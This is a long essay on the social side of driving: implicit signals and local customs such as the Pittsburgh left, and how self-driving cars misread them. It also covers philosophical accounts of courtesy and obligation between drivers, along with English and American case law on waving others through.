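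Most of what the social scientists saw was harder to pass on to the engineers, who needed to know what the car should do in each situation. The social scientists thought that this depended on the time of day, the weather, the neighbourhood and who else was about, and that no list of situations would be complete. For instance, a driver slows down for children playing beside the road, but a car can only do the same if its software can recognise that they are playing. Perception has improved greatly since 2016, which makes it easier for a car to recognise children playing but does not help engineers complete the list of situations.

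In *Driving in Roundabouts*, Sánchez-García and Araújo object to engineers' usual assumption that a driver takes in information, processes it and arrives at a decision. They follow ecological psychology, which holds that skilled people perceive affordances, the opportunities for action that their surroundings offer them. On this account, a driver approaching a roundabout sees a gap she can get into and adjusts her speed to keep it available, rather than measuring the gap and comparing it with a minimum.

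They conclude that current models of decision-making cannot solve the problems between human drivers and self-driving cars. Three examples and no measurements are weak support for such a broad conclusion. Even if people never calculate gaps, a machine can, as Boss did in 2007. Their argument about timing is more persuasive. The driver's approach changes what the others do, so a rule written for the gap she first saw may no longer fit when she gets there.

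### A family at the kerb

Drivers can wave or nod, but they seem to do so rarely. *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (2021), by Yee Mun Lee and colleagues, is based on 701 encounters observed in Athens, Leeds and Munich. Drivers negotiate mostly through how they move their vehicles. In *Human-Vehicle Interfaces* (2017), Risto, Emmenegger and colleagues call some of these movements gestures, because drivers make them specifically to communicate. Hand gestures may still be needed in unclear cases, as Şahin İppoliti, Weibert and colleagues suggest in *Analysis of Driver and Pedestrian Gesture Use in the Boston Area*, a study of drivers who yielded to pedestrians.

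Barry Brown, who studies how people interact with computers, has identified five elements of this communication in traffic: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Road users combine them to make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests (Brown, 2024, *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*). A driver who slows early and lets a gap open in front of her is usually offering it to someone, but if she closes up to the car ahead, she is refusing. A driver who creeps over the line at a side road is asking to come out, and if he keeps creeping, he is no longer waiting for permission. Haddington and Rauniomaa (2014), in *Interaction between road users*, studied such offers of space in recordings of British traffic. Offers are also directed at particular road users, and a gap in a queue might be meant for the car at the side road, for a cyclist, or for nobody.

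In a 2009 test, a Google self-driving car got stuck at a four-way stop because it waited for the other drivers to stop completely and they kept inching forward. Google's engineers later programmed the car to edge forward if other drivers did not let it take its turn. A written rule can therefore make a car creep forward, but working out what other drivers mean when they creep forward has been harder.

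Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen, who had worked on the Nissan project, studied such difficulties in *The Halting Problem* (2023). They closely analysed short sequences from 70 YouTube videos, 18 hours in all, in which enthusiasts tested self-driving cars. The cars were Waymos and Teslas, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Self-driving vehicles fall short on understanding social interactions*. The researchers found that the cars sometimes did not yield when they should have, and sometimes did not go when others yielded to them.

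*Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (University of Copenhagen, 2023) describes a family of four standing at the kerb of a residential street with no pedestrian crossing. A driverless car slows down as it approaches. People waiting to cross naturally take this as an offer, since a driver who slows has probably seen them and is making a gap. The two adults decline by waving the car on. A human driver would usually speed up again at this point, perhaps with a wave back, and the exchange would take a few seconds.

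Instead the car stops right beside them. After a refusal, a stop looks like insistence, as when somebody holding a door will not go through first. The car stays there for 11 seconds, and with each second the family has more reason to think the driver is waiting for them, because a driver who wanted to go would have gone. They step into the road, and the car starts to move. It must look to them as if the driver has withdrawn the offer just as they accepted it. They jump back onto the pavement, and a passenger opens a window to shout an apology and explain that the car is driving itself.

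Each movement was sensible by itself. It is prudent to slow down and stop near pedestrians, and reasonable to go after 11 seconds with nobody in the road. An engineer could write and defend a rule for each movement. The problem was the sequence, because each movement changed what the next one would mean to the people watching.

The researchers point out that people cannot tell whether a stationary car is yielding or stuck. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes the same problem indoors, where an airport cleaning robot halted in the path of a couple and a mother with her child. The robot would probably have been out of their way if it had kept going. Instead, both groups stopped too, and neither could tell whether it was letting them pass.

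The videos cannot show how often cars behave like this, since people upload the drives that are worth watching. They also do not show whether the software missed the family's wave, detected it and gave it no weight, or was waiting for something else. The companies have largely rebuilt their software since, but the problem has not gone away. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown still describes social interaction on the road as something computers struggle with. Everyday Sociology Blog's *Driving While Human* (2026) gives a first-hand account of getting stuck behind a Waymo that had stopped on a residential street for no visible reason. The Waymo then reversed towards the writer's car twice, and both times she had to honk and back up. This is only one anecdote, but like the family, she could not tell what the car was doing.

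### The Pittsburgh left and other local customs

A newcomer to Pittsburgh faces a milder version of the same problem when the light turns green and the oncoming car immediately turns left. Local drivers know to let that car go first.

The custom makes sense on narrow streets with one lane each way, where a car waiting to turn left blocks everyone behind it. If that car goes first, the queue can move, and the oncoming driver loses only a few seconds. The custom applies only to the first car in the queue, and it does not give its driver priority over pedestrians, who may be starting to cross the side street on the same green light.

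A written rule could allow a driver to turn across oncoming traffic if they are first in the queue, the light has just changed, the crossing is clear, and the oncoming driver is holding back. The last condition is hard to judge, because an oncoming driver who is slow to start may be offering the turn or looking at a phone, and the turning driver has about a second to decide which.

The philosopher David Lewis explained in *Convention* (1969) how such a custom can persist without a law behind it. When people repeatedly need to coordinate and could do so in more than one way, each has a reason to follow the way most people expect. Drivers facing each other at a green light mainly want to avoid colliding, and either order would achieve that. In Phoenix the oncoming driver goes first, as the law provides, but in Pittsburgh a visitor who insists on the legal order may cause a collision.

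Holger Caesar and colleagues at Motional, a driverless-car company, mentioned the custom when they presented nuPlan (2021), a large collection of recorded driving for testing planning software. The recordings come from four cities and include Pittsburgh's left turns, double parking in Boston, crowded pick-up points outside Las Vegas casinos, and traffic on the left in Singapore.

Differences between countries can be much larger. At signalled crossings, Marie Pelé and colleagues (2017) observed about 42% of pedestrians crossing on red in Strasbourg, against about 2% in Nagoya. A car that assumes pedestrians will wait for green would be dangerous in Strasbourg, while one that treats everyone at a red signal as likely to step out would make slow progress in Nagoya. The meaning of a headlight flash also varies. A participant in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), a study of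 people who use driverless taxis, complained that the cars do not flash their headlights to say thank you, though in Britain the same flash usually means "come in".

Such comparisons describe averages, and the turning margins Smith and colleagues reported varied even from one junction to another. A single setting for "Swedish driving" would miss much of this variation.

Companies moving into new places now rely mostly on more data. Wayve reported in 2025 that its software, developed in Britain, needed about 500 hours of American driving data, collected over eight weeks, to perform as well in the United States as it did in Britain, even though Americans drive on the other side of the road. But the company chose its own measure of performance, and a general measure could improve a lot while the car still mishandled a custom that comes up once a day.

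In *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (2024), Boyi Li and colleagues instead gave a language model the local drivers' handbook and had it revise the car's plan to match. People can then read the rules the car is supposed to follow. But a handbook contains only what the authorities are willing to print. A car that relied on Pennsylvania's handbook would wait for the oncoming traffic, and the drivers behind it would soon honk.

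For *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles*, Dong, van Arem and Farah (2025) began with 1,542 search results from four databases. They concluded that research on driving norms and implicit communication in different cultures was still limited.

### Putting a number on consideration

One reply to the sociologists is that engineers can model a custom without fully understanding it. If drivers weigh their own interests against other people's in a fairly stable way, a program might be able to estimate the weights. Wilko Schwarting and colleagues at MIT and Delft tried this in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (2019), using social value orientation, an idea from social psychology.

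Psychologists measure it by asking people to choose between ways of dividing money between themselves and a stranger. They express the result as an angle, φ, which sets how much a person cares about each share:

value = cos(φ) × own gain + sin(φ) × other's gain

At 0 degrees the cosine is 1 and the sine is 0, so only the driver's own gain counts. At 45 degrees both people's gains count equally, and at 90 degrees only the other person's gain counts. Below 0 degrees the other person's gain counts as a loss, as it would for a driver who would slow down just to keep someone else behind.

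Suppose that letting another car turn delays an oncoming driver by 3 seconds and saves the other driver 5. For the oncoming driver, the value of yielding is −3 cos(φ) + 5 sin(φ), and the value of going first is zero. Yielding is better when tan(φ) is greater than 3/5, which means φ is above about 31 degrees. At 20 degrees, yielding has a value of about −1.1, so the driver goes first. At 45 degrees, the value is about +1.4, so the driver yields.

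The result depends heavily on whom one counts. Suppose the turning car and four cars waiting behind it each save 5 seconds, while three cars behind the oncoming driver each lose 3. The others then gain 25 − 9 = 16 seconds in total, and the threshold falls to about 11 degrees, so even a fairly selfish driver would yield. With nobody behind the turning car and the same three behind the oncoming driver, the others lose 4 seconds overall, and no angle from 0 to 90 degrees justifies yielding. This fits the observation that the Pittsburgh left makes most sense where one turning car holds up a queue.

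Schwarting and colleagues estimated the other driver's angle from how the driver moved, rather than from a questionnaire. Their program compared the driver's actual path with the paths that drivers at various angles would have chosen. It then treated the encounter as a game in which each driver's best move depends on the other's, and looked for a pair of plans that neither driver would want to change given the other's plan. On recordings of motorway traffic, allowing for drivers' differing angles reduced errors in predicting their paths by 25%.

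The work addressed a weakness of self-driving cars at the time. According to RoboValley's *Predicting people's driving personality*, developers programmed them to assume that all humans act the same way, which made the cars so cautious at four-way stops that other drivers became frustrated. Since then, prediction models such as Waymo's MotionLM have learned how drivers respond to one another directly from recordings, without an explicit angle. These models can represent more than a single number can, but nobody can read from them an estimate of how considerate a particular driver is.

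Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, compared a car that always yielded, one that always went first, and one that responded to what the human driver was doing. The responsive car caused the people around it less stress and hesitation than either of the others.

The formula has limits as a description of driving. It measures everything on one scale, but a few seconds saved are hard to compare with a small chance of hitting a child. It also gives the same estimate at first for a driver who leaves a gap out of consideration and one who leaves it because they are half asleep. The game can also have more than one stable solution, such as "you go, I wait" and "I go, you wait", and local custom often decides between them when the drivers' angles do not.

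Recordings can show whether an estimate of another driver's angle was good. But a manufacturer has to choose the angle for its own car, and recorded traffic cannot show that it chose correctly.

### Cars that always give way

A cautious manufacturer might choose an angle close to 90 degrees, so that its cars nearly always yield. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Adam Millard-Ball considered how pedestrians would respond to such cars. He compared crossing the road to the game of chicken, in which two people head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A pedestrian has good reason to cross if the time she saves is worth more to her than the risk, which is the chance that the driver fails to stop multiplied by the harm she would suffer if hit. With human drivers that chance is small, but the harm is so great that she often waits. If she knows the car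 will always stop, the risk almost disappears and she can walk out whenever she likes.

Millard-Ball thought this could make cities more pleasant to walk in, but the cars would make slow progress in busy streets. People might then prefer to drive themselves, or city governments might start restricting where people can cross. His argument comes from a model, not observation, but some anecdotes fit it. In The Autopian's *Waymo Report Suggests Automated Vehicles Are Better at Avoiding Crashes Than Humans*, a driver is stuck behind a Waymo that has a green light but does not enter the junction, because pedestrians keep crossing in front of it. According to the article, the pedestrians are confident that the car will do nothing about it.

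Better evidence is scarce. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reports that the first field studies of how human drivers adapt to automated cars mostly examined one car following another and neglected the more complicated encounters at urban junctions. The word "exploit" is also easy to overuse. A pedestrian who steps onto a marked crossing where drivers must yield is not exploiting a car that stops, because the car is only giving her the legal priority that human drivers often fail to give.

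Still, passivity inconveniences other people, such as the driver stuck behind the Waymo. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in late 2025 that Waymo's taxis had begun to drive more like New York cabbies, pulling away as soon as the light changed and pushing harder for space. The company said it wanted them to be "confidently assertive" and had needed this to expand in San Francisco's crowded streets.

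Millard-Ball's argument implies a limit to how far this can go. A human driver can discourage people from stepping out because they are not quite sure he will stop. No company can allow its cars to pose that threat deliberately, so the car has to brake for anyone who steps out anyway. But it can move off promptly and steadily, which gives people at the kerb less reason to think it is waiting for them. If the car had done this when the family waved it on, they would have had nothing to misunderstand. Regular pedestrians may learn, however, that a car that moves off confidently will still brake for them, and the company would then have to adjust its cars again.

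### Common practice and good practice

Assertive driving also raises the question of which human habits a car should adopt. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin observed that drivers often cross a double yellow line to get round a turning car, and that on some roads the socially acceptable speed is above the limit. According to Department for Transport measurements, more than four in ten drivers in Britain exceed a 30 mph limit when the road is clear. A network trained only to match what human drivers did will learn to speed.

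Programmers have also copied such habits deliberately. Google's engineers said in 2014 that their cars could exceed the limit by up to ten miles an hour when the surrounding traffic was going faster, because staying slow could be more dangerous. Tesla let its driver-assistance software roll through some four-way stops at up to 5.6 mph if it detected nobody nearby, as many Americans do. In 2022 the company had to recall nearly 54,000 cars to remove the feature, because the law requires drivers to stop, however common it is to roll through. Rolling through could also have endangered a pedestrian whom the cameras had missed.

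A serious argument for copying what people do is that other drivers plan around what they expect, and a car that stops completely where everyone else rolls may get hit from behind. RoboValley suggests that impatient drivers may explain why most of the incidents involving self-driving cars at that time were rear-end collisions. A practice being common therefore gives a car's designers a reason to allow for it, and sometimes to copy it, but is a weaker reason to think it is good. Cyclists would be wise to expect drivers like the 30% in Sweden who failed to yield at signed cycle crossings, but nobody would offer those drivers as a model.

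In *Traffic Culture*, a study of drivers in northern Denmark, Jørgensen distinguishes between law, moral norms and actual behaviour, which makes the customs in this field easier to judge. Piggybacking breaks the legal order of priority, but it delays other drivers by only a second or two, and they generally accept it. A driver who cuts across a cyclist also breaks that order, but he saves time by endangering someone who hasn't agreed to it. The Pittsburgh left has elements of both. The oncoming driver lets the other driver turn, though whether he owes him that courtesy is a separate question. But the turning car might hit people stepping out to cross the side street, who have no part in the arrangement.

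Developers can try to train only on good driving by removing recordings in which people speed, or by penalising speeding in simulation. Speeding is easy to identify because the limit is a number, so software can find every breach. Before developers can remove inconsiderate merges or badly judged left turns, somebody has to decide which merges are inconsiderate and which turns are badly judged. If experienced drivers label them, the labels will record those drivers' judgement, and drivers from Pittsburgh and Phoenix may well disagree about the same turn.

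## Letting another driver in and other obligations that no rule states

Anyone who calls a merge inconsiderate assumes that the driver owed other people something better. Suppose a driver in a slow queue on a main road sees a man waiting to pull out of a side road just ahead of her. She has priority, and the car in front has moved up. She can either follow it and block his way or wait a few seconds and let him out. Most people would think better of her for letting him out, but it is less clear whether she owes it to him.

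Rule 151 of Britain's Highway Code advises drivers in slow-moving traffic to allow access into and from side roads, because blocking them adds to congestion. This is only advice, and the reason given concerns traffic flow rather than the waiting driver. If only one driver is waiting to pull out, letting him in will do little for congestion, but his five-minute wait is still a reason to do so. Germany's duty of mutual consideration also leaves open whether to let him in.

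### Taking less than one's due

Aristotle discussed equitable people, who do not press their legal advantage, in *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He argued that equity is a kind of justice that corrects the law, which explained how equity and justice could both be good even though they seem to differ. Laws have to be general, but no general statement is correct for every case in some matters. Lawmakers therefore lay down what holds in most cases, knowing that it will be wrong in some. Aristotle blamed the variety of human action for this, not the law or the lawmaker. He thought exceptions should be decided as the lawmaker would have decided them if present. He compared such decisions to the lead measuring rule used by builders on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of each stone.

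Priority for the main road seems open to this kind of correction. The rule keeps through traffic moving and saves drivers from guessing who will go first. In a queue that is barely moving, it does little for through traffic and can trap the man in the side road for a long time. A lawmaker who had thought of this might have added an exception, though the driver in the queue does not need one because the law already allows her to wait. The end of the chapter fits her better, where Aristotle describes the equitable man as someone who does not insist on his rights when that would harm others, and who will take less than his due even when the law is on his side.

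However, some of the time she gives away belongs to other drivers. Suppose that letting the man out delays her and each of the ten drivers behind her by four seconds, and saves him a minute. The eleven drivers lose 44 seconds in total, and only she chose to. Aristotle's equitable man gives up his own share, but she is dividing a small amount of time among strangers, which is closer to what a judge does.

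Aristotle thought this takes judgement, which he defined in *Of judgment* as correct discernment of what is equitable. He advised paying attention to the opinions of experienced people even when they cannot prove them, because experience has taught them to see correctly. He explained in *Prudence compared with statesmanship and other forms of knowledge* that prudence, or practical wisdom, deals with particular facts, which people come to know only through experience, so a young man can be good at geometry but not yet prudent. At the side road, these facts include whether the man is looking her way, whether the driver behind expects her to stop, and whether anyone is riding up the outside of the queue.

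Aristotle called equity a sort of justice, which makes it more than kindness. But he described it as a trait of the person who shows it, and nothing in the chapter implies that the man in the side road has a right to complain if the driver doesn't let him in.

### A demand that nobody makes

The Danish theologian Knud Ejler Løgstrup argued in *The Ethical Demand* (1956) that people trust one another by default and become guarded only for a reason. In his view, a person who trusts someone puts part of his life in her hands, and she ought to use that power for his good. A driver who needs to join a main road and edges his bonnet into it trusts the drivers there not to hit it, and how long he waits depends on them.

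Løgstrup called this demand silent. It is separate from the requests the man makes by indicating and looking at the driver in the queue. Stephen Darwall, in *Beyond the Ethical Demand (Book 1); and, Concern for the Other*, a review of two books by and about Løgstrup, draws out two consequences. The other person has no right to make the demand, and it requires whatever will actually benefit him, which may not be what he wants. Suppose the man wants the driver to wave him out, but she sees in her mirror a motorcyclist overtaking the queue. On Løgstrup's view, care for the man requires her not to wave him out, because the motorcyclist could hit him.

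This explains how she could feel bound to consider him although he has no claim on her. It gives her much less help in deciding what to do. Løgstrup thought the demand was absolute and impossible to fulfil, so a driver who has let nine cars out faces it again with the tenth. The people behind her also depend on her, and caring for them is a reason not to let another car out. Løgstrup accepted that the demand contains no explicit directive and that she would have to start afresh in each situation.

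In later work Løgstrup thought even less of duty. He came to see trust, openness and mercy as spontaneous expressions of life, and morality as a substitute when they fail. In one of his illustrations, from a novel by Joseph Conrad, a ship's crew rush to free a despised shipmate from a flooded cabin, at great risk to themselves, and begin to hate him once they have time to reflect. By this standard, a driver who spontaneously lets the man out is better than one who does so because she thinks she ought to.

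Darwall objects that Løgstrup leaves no room for people to make claims on one another as equals. Lighting a woman's cigarette because she asked does her no good, but it respects her authority over her own life. If this is right, a waiting driver's look from the side road is a request that matters in itself. The driver on the main road can refuse, perhaps because of the people behind her, but pretending not to have seen him would be a small insult.

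### Strangers going the same way

In *Walking Together*, Margaret Gilbert (1990) gave an account of obligations that depend on neither need nor virtue. In her example, Sue Jones is out walking alone when a man in a black cloak starts to walk about a foot away from her. They are clearly not going for a walk together. Gilbert argued that this would still be true if both wanted to keep walking side by side, and even if each knew that the other wanted to.

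To show what is missing, she imagined that Sue and the man, Jack, really are on a walk together and that he draws ahead without noticing. Sue may call out, somewhat critically, that she can't keep up. She is entitled to rebuke him, and he is obliged to notice and do something about it. If they merely had the same goal, she might wish he would slow down, but she would not be entitled to rebuke him.

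Gilbert thought this standing comes from a joint commitment. When Jack asks to join Sue on a walk and she says she would like some company, each has openly expressed willingness to pursue the walk with the other as a single body. They become bound at the same time, unlike people who exchange promises, and afterwards neither can withdraw alone. Gilbert doubted that the resulting obligations were moral, since people with no concept of moral duty could presumably still go for a walk together. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (2022), she again described needing the others' concurrence to leave early as a mark of acting together.

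Drivers in a queue are mostly like Sue and the man in the black cloak. They are going the same way and all want the traffic to move, and everyone knows this, but none of them has offered to do it with the others. They do rebuke one another, with their horns and in harsher ways, but this is weak evidence of a joint commitment, because even without one, a driver who is cut up can complain that the other driver endangered her. Gilbert's caution about large groups also gives a reason to doubt that everyone who drives thereby agrees to help everyone else get home. She questioned whether all Americans form a group in her sense, and the drivers on a main road at six o'clock have even less in common.

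So in her sense the driver owes the man nothing at first. But suppose she catches his eye and waves, and he nods. Both have now shown that they are willing for him to go while she waits, and both know it. If she lurches forward when he is halfway out, he has a complaint that he would not have had before they exchanged signals. He in turn owes it to her to go promptly instead of finishing a text message. The commitment ends once he is out. German law requires drivers to have reached an understanding before one relies on the other's giving way, and that is roughly the moment when this commitment begins.

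Michael Bratman (2008) also tried to distinguish acting together from the merely coordinated activities of "me and the Stranger", but in terms of the ordinary intentions of individuals. In *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992), he wrote that the participants respond to one another, are committed to the joint activity, and are committed to supporting each other in it. Two people who paint a house together each intend that they paint it, and intend this to come about through the other's intention as well as their own. Their plans must also be compatible, which they aren't if one insists on red all over and the other on blue. *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* lists further conditions, including that each person's intention persists because the other's does, and that all of this is common knowledge.

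Drivers in a queue are mutually responsive, since each adjusts to the car ahead. But each does so for the sake of her own journey and would not go back to help if that car failed to get home, so by Bratman's standard the queue is not a shared activity. The wave and the nod exchanged when a driver lets another out come closer to one. For a few seconds she intends him to pull out by his own decision, and she would probably wait if he stalled, at least briefly.

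The two philosophers disagree about where the obligation comes from. Bratman proposed separating people's shared intention from any obligations between them. Such obligations can then be real, and can justify criticism, without being part of what it is to act together. He had earlier explained them with a moral principle from Thomas Scanlon, that people who deliberately give someone an assurance he wants generally have to honour it. On this account, the driver must stay put because she has led the man to rely on her.

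Bratman's explanation seems better suited to the road, because assurances matter there mainly when someone could get hurt. The obligations Gilbert describes would hold even if breaking them harmed nobody, and people may not feel bound in that way in traffic. If the driver waves the man in but changes her mind before he has released his handbrake, he may think her odd, but he is unlikely to think she needed his permission to change it.

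### Would self-interest be enough?

Lewis's account of convention explains how the Pittsburgh left persists, and it requires neither trust nor commitment. He counts a regularity in what people do in a recurring situation as a convention if nearly everyone conforms and expects the others to, and everyone prefers to conform as long as the others do. People must also have roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes, and there must be an alternative they would have followed if the others had. All of this must be common knowledge. When a telephone call is cut off, for example, each caller wants to ring back only if the other is waiting, and it hardly matters who does which. Keeping to one side of the road works the same way.

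The meaning of the driver's wave can be a convention of this kind, and so can the order in which cars go once she has offered. But making the offer does not fit the definition. Suppose again that letting the man out delays her by four seconds and saves him sixty, ignoring the cars behind. If she is in the queue one day and in the side road the next, she is 56 seconds better off in a town where everybody lets people out than in one where nobody does. She does even better if everybody else lets people out and she doesn't, because she gains the sixty seconds without losing the four. Someone who wants only to save time will therefore close the gap whatever other people do.

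In a village where people recognise each other's cars, a selfish driver might still let the man out, expecting him to return the favour. But people also let each other in on city roads, where they will probably never meet again. Lewis could add that drivers care what others think of them, and he observed that people usually think badly of someone who breaks a convention they were counting on. So shared expectation and self-interest, if self-interest includes a wish for approval, can explain much of how drivers treat each other. But explaining why people behave this way doesn't settle whether the driver ought to let the man out.

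Gilbert holds in *Joint Commitment* that social conventions, too, have a joint commitment at their core. In the example of the walk, Jack tells Sue to choose the way at each fork, and after a while she does so automatically. When he then chooses one himself, she says she thought she was supposed to decide, and he apologises. If Jack had only upset a prediction, he would have had little to apologise for. Drivers whom nobody lets in also seem to feel wronged, not just surprised. That feeling does not show that they are right, since a commuter whom others let out every morning could easily come to think he is entitled to it.

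In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre used the word "practice" for a complex, socially established form of cooperation whose standards of excellence are part of the activity itself. People who try to meet those standards achieve what he called internal goods, which they could not get in any other way. He imagined a child who plays chess only because an adult gives him sweets for winning. As long as the child wants only the sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. Once he comes to care about the analytical skill and imagination that chess calls for, cheating would deprive only him of what he wants.

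On this view, getting home early is an external good, like the sweets. The internal good of driving might be a journey that goes smoothly for everyone it affects, and a driver who blocks every side road would be driving badly however skilfully she handled the car. But it is doubtful that driving is a practice in MacIntyre's sense. He counted architecture but not bricklaying, and many commuters would take a train if there were one. Perhaps driving is a practice for some lorry drivers and police drivers. The woman in the queue may just be using a skill to get somewhere, in which case driving's standards of excellence have no special authority over her.

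Matthew Crawford, a philosopher and motorcycle mechanic, writes in *Why We Drive* (2020) that to drive is "to exercise one's skill at being free" (quoted in a sympathetic review by Gray, 2020). He is suspicious of schemes that replace drivers' judgement with automatic control. One of his examples is Germany in the 1930s, where the Nazis abolished speed limits and expected a "traffic community" to practise chivalry instead. Road deaths rose to the highest rate in Europe, and speed limits were back by 1939. Much of the autobahn network has no speed limit today either, but Germany now has one of the lowest road death rates in the world. Crawford concludes that nobody can create a traffic community by decree, because it has to grow over time out of norms that have become part of people's dispositions.

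The German case supports the claim about decrees. It is much weaker evidence that norms caused the improvement, since cars, roads, seat belts and emergency medicine all improved over the same decades. The law also helped the norms grow by making mutual consideration a duty. As Gray points out, the desert races and demolition derbies that Crawford describes are very different from the routine of a commuter who has no alternative to the car.

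### Is there a rule after all?

A sceptic could say that what all of these philosophers were looking for is already written down. "Take reasonable care of others" is a rule, and so is the prohibition on driving without reasonable consideration for other road users, though both are very general. The driver's obligation to the man would then go beyond the specific rules of the road, but a general rule would still cover it.

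Joel Marks defends this idea in *The Right Way to Make a Left Turn*. He is stuck at an American junction behind a car that is waiting to turn left and has not pulled over far enough for others to pass. Driving manuals presumably have a rule about this, but a driver could also work it out from the Golden Rule, utilitarianism, Kant or Zen. Marks concludes that rules are signs of an underlying principle, and that anyone who grasped the principle could learn the rules faster, bypass them, or make new ones as situations arose.

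The moral theories agree about Marks's left turn because the turning driver loses nothing by pulling over. They agree less about the side road. By the Golden Rule, the driver should let the man out, because she would want that in his place, but she should also keep moving, because she would want that if she were in the car behind. A utilitarian would add up the seconds gained and lost, which on the figures above balance when fourteen cars are waiting behind her. With more than fourteen, she should close the gap. A Kantian would forbid her to treat the man as a mere obstacle, but she can drive on without doing that.

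"Reasonable care" also fits this case poorly, because it protects people from harm, and a driver who waits another minute to be let in has not been harmed. "Reasonable consideration" fits better. Under section 3ZA of the Road Traffic Act 1988, drivers breach it only if their driving inconveniences somebody, and closing the gap does inconvenience the driver who is waiting. But a court seems unlikely to convict someone just for taking the priority that the law gave them.

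Marks admits that nobody could derive everything from one principle on every occasion, because the fewer the rules, the longer the inferences. A supporter of Aristotle would go further and say that the principle guides nobody who lacks judgement. Aristotle pointed out in *Prudence compared with statesmanship and other forms of knowledge* that deliberation can go wrong about either the general principle or the particular case. Someone may wrongly think that all heavy water is unwholesome, or that this water is heavy. Similarly, a learner who sincerely wants to take care of others might stop dead on a fast road to let somebody out, and the driver behind might run into her. Her principle would be right, but she would have failed to see that nobody on that road expected a car to stop.

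This reply is mostly right but overstated. Even the clumsy learner benefits from the principle, because it gives her a reason to look for people her stopping might affect. She needs little judgement to apply it in obvious cases, such as recognising that driving at a pedestrian is inconsiderate. More specific rules can also make up for some of the judgement she lacks. Her instructor could tell her to let out one car at a time, only if the queue has already stopped, and only after checking both mirrors. She could follow that rule in her first week and would usually do the right thing. There would still be exceptions, such as when an ambulance is coming up behind her, and someone would have to add them to the rule as they came to light.

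The sceptic is therefore right that a rule covers the side-road case. The rule may even be specific enough to judge the driver by afterwards, but an engineer would still have to turn "reasonable" into speeds, distances and a number of cars.

### When the favour causes the crash

The driver in the queue can lawfully close the gap, and if she does, the man has no claim against her. But if she lets him out, she has to take some care over how she does it. In the typical accident, she waves, he pulls out in front of her, and a motorcyclist overtaking the queue hits his car.

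English courts have usually found that a driver who waves another through is not liable for a resulting collision. In *Clarke v Winchurch* (1969), a bus driver flashed his headlights to let a car cross in front of him, and a moped overtaking the bus collided with the car. The Court of Appeal held that the bus driver was not negligent, because the flash meant only that he would let the car pass, not that the road beyond the bus was clear. The court also found that the car's driver was not negligent, because he had inched out.

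In other cases, courts have held the driver who accepted the favour partly to blame. In *Powell v Moody* (1966), a motorcyclist overtaking a queue hit a car that was emerging from a side road through a gap. The court put 80% of the blame on the motorcyclist and 20% on the car's driver. In *Worsfold v Howe* (1980), the trial judge thought that *Clarke* protected any driver who inched out. The Court of Appeal held that *Clarke* had laid down no such principle, and divided the blame equally between the car driver and the motorcyclist.

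In *Nolde Bros. v. Wray* (1980), the Supreme Court of Virginia treated a wave much as the English judges had treated the flash. Some American courts have read more into a gesture. In *Sweet v. Ringwelski* (1961), a driver stopped and motioned a ten-year-old girl to cross, and a car in the next lane hit her. Michigan's Supreme Court held that a jury could find the driver who had motioned negligent. The decisions are easier to reconcile if liability depends on how the other person is likely to take the signal. An adult driver should know that someone sitting in a queue cannot guarantee that the next lane is clear, but a child may well think that an adult has checked.

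Courtesy and obligation are fairly easy to tell apart in these cases. The driver may refuse to let the man out, since doing so is a courtesy. But she is obliged to stay put once he has started, and not to encourage him to do something she can see is dangerous. The man must still look for himself, even if she waves him out. Both of them also have obligations to the motorcyclist, who took no part in the exchange.

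They also suggest that a better way to be courteous is to hang back and leave the gap without waving or flashing the headlights, so that the man decides for himself whether it is safe to use. Rule 195 of the Highway Code similarly advises drivers not to wave pedestrians across a zebra crossing, because another vehicle may be approaching. Few learners would guess that leaving out the friendly gesture can be more considerate. This is perhaps the best example of what Aristotle's experienced person sees, though once someone has noticed it, it can be written as a short rule.

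### A gap with nobody at the wheel

Finally, the car in the queue might be a driverless taxi with a sleeping passenger. The man in the side road would see no driver. The taxi cannot form a joint commitment with him in Gilbert's sense, because it has no will, and he cannot sensibly rebuke it. He may still rely on it. The company that runs the taxi knows that people will take a stationary car with a gap in front of it as an offer, as the family at the kerb did. If it designs its cars to leave such gaps, it has some responsibility not to let them drive into the people who accept. This argument requires only Bratman's separate moral principle about assurance, not a driver who shares an intention with the man.

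Somebody decided earlier, for many side roads at once, whether the taxi should offer to let another driver in. In *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars*, Himmelreich describes joining a laboratory at Stanford and expecting to discuss whom a car should kill in an unavoidable crash. The engineers wanted to talk about how it should approach a pedestrian crossing. He came to think that their question was harder because "algorithms become policy," meaning that small decisions about everyday driving add up when they apply to every car.

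This puts the company in the position of Aristotle's lawmaker, who writes in general terms for cases that nobody has seen yet, except that no equitable person sits in the car to correct the rule when it fits badly. Remote assistance, in which people at a distance help when a car's software flags uncertainty, does little to replace that person, because a taxi can drive past the side road without flagging any.

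A policy on yielding can also be fairer than relying on personal favour. Drivers who yield as a kindness can choose whom to yield to, and they do not choose fairly. Himmelreich cites research in Portland in which twice as many cars passed black pedestrians at crossings as white pedestrians, and the black pedestrians waited a third longer. A company could make its taxis yield to everyone alike, provided that they have not learned the same bias from training on human driving. It would then owe people an explanation of how much of its passengers' time it gives to everyone else, which no individual driver ever had to decide.

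Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that when a self-driving car hurts someone, the trouble is too many responsible people, not too few. Many writers have worried that nobody will be responsible, since the passenger had no control and the engineers could not foresee the accident. Kiener starts with a case of Bernard Williams's, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver deserves no blame, but it would be callous of him to call it bad luck and walk away, and the child's parents may ask him to explain himself. On Kiener's account, a person has to answer for a harm, even if he was not at fault, when he caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

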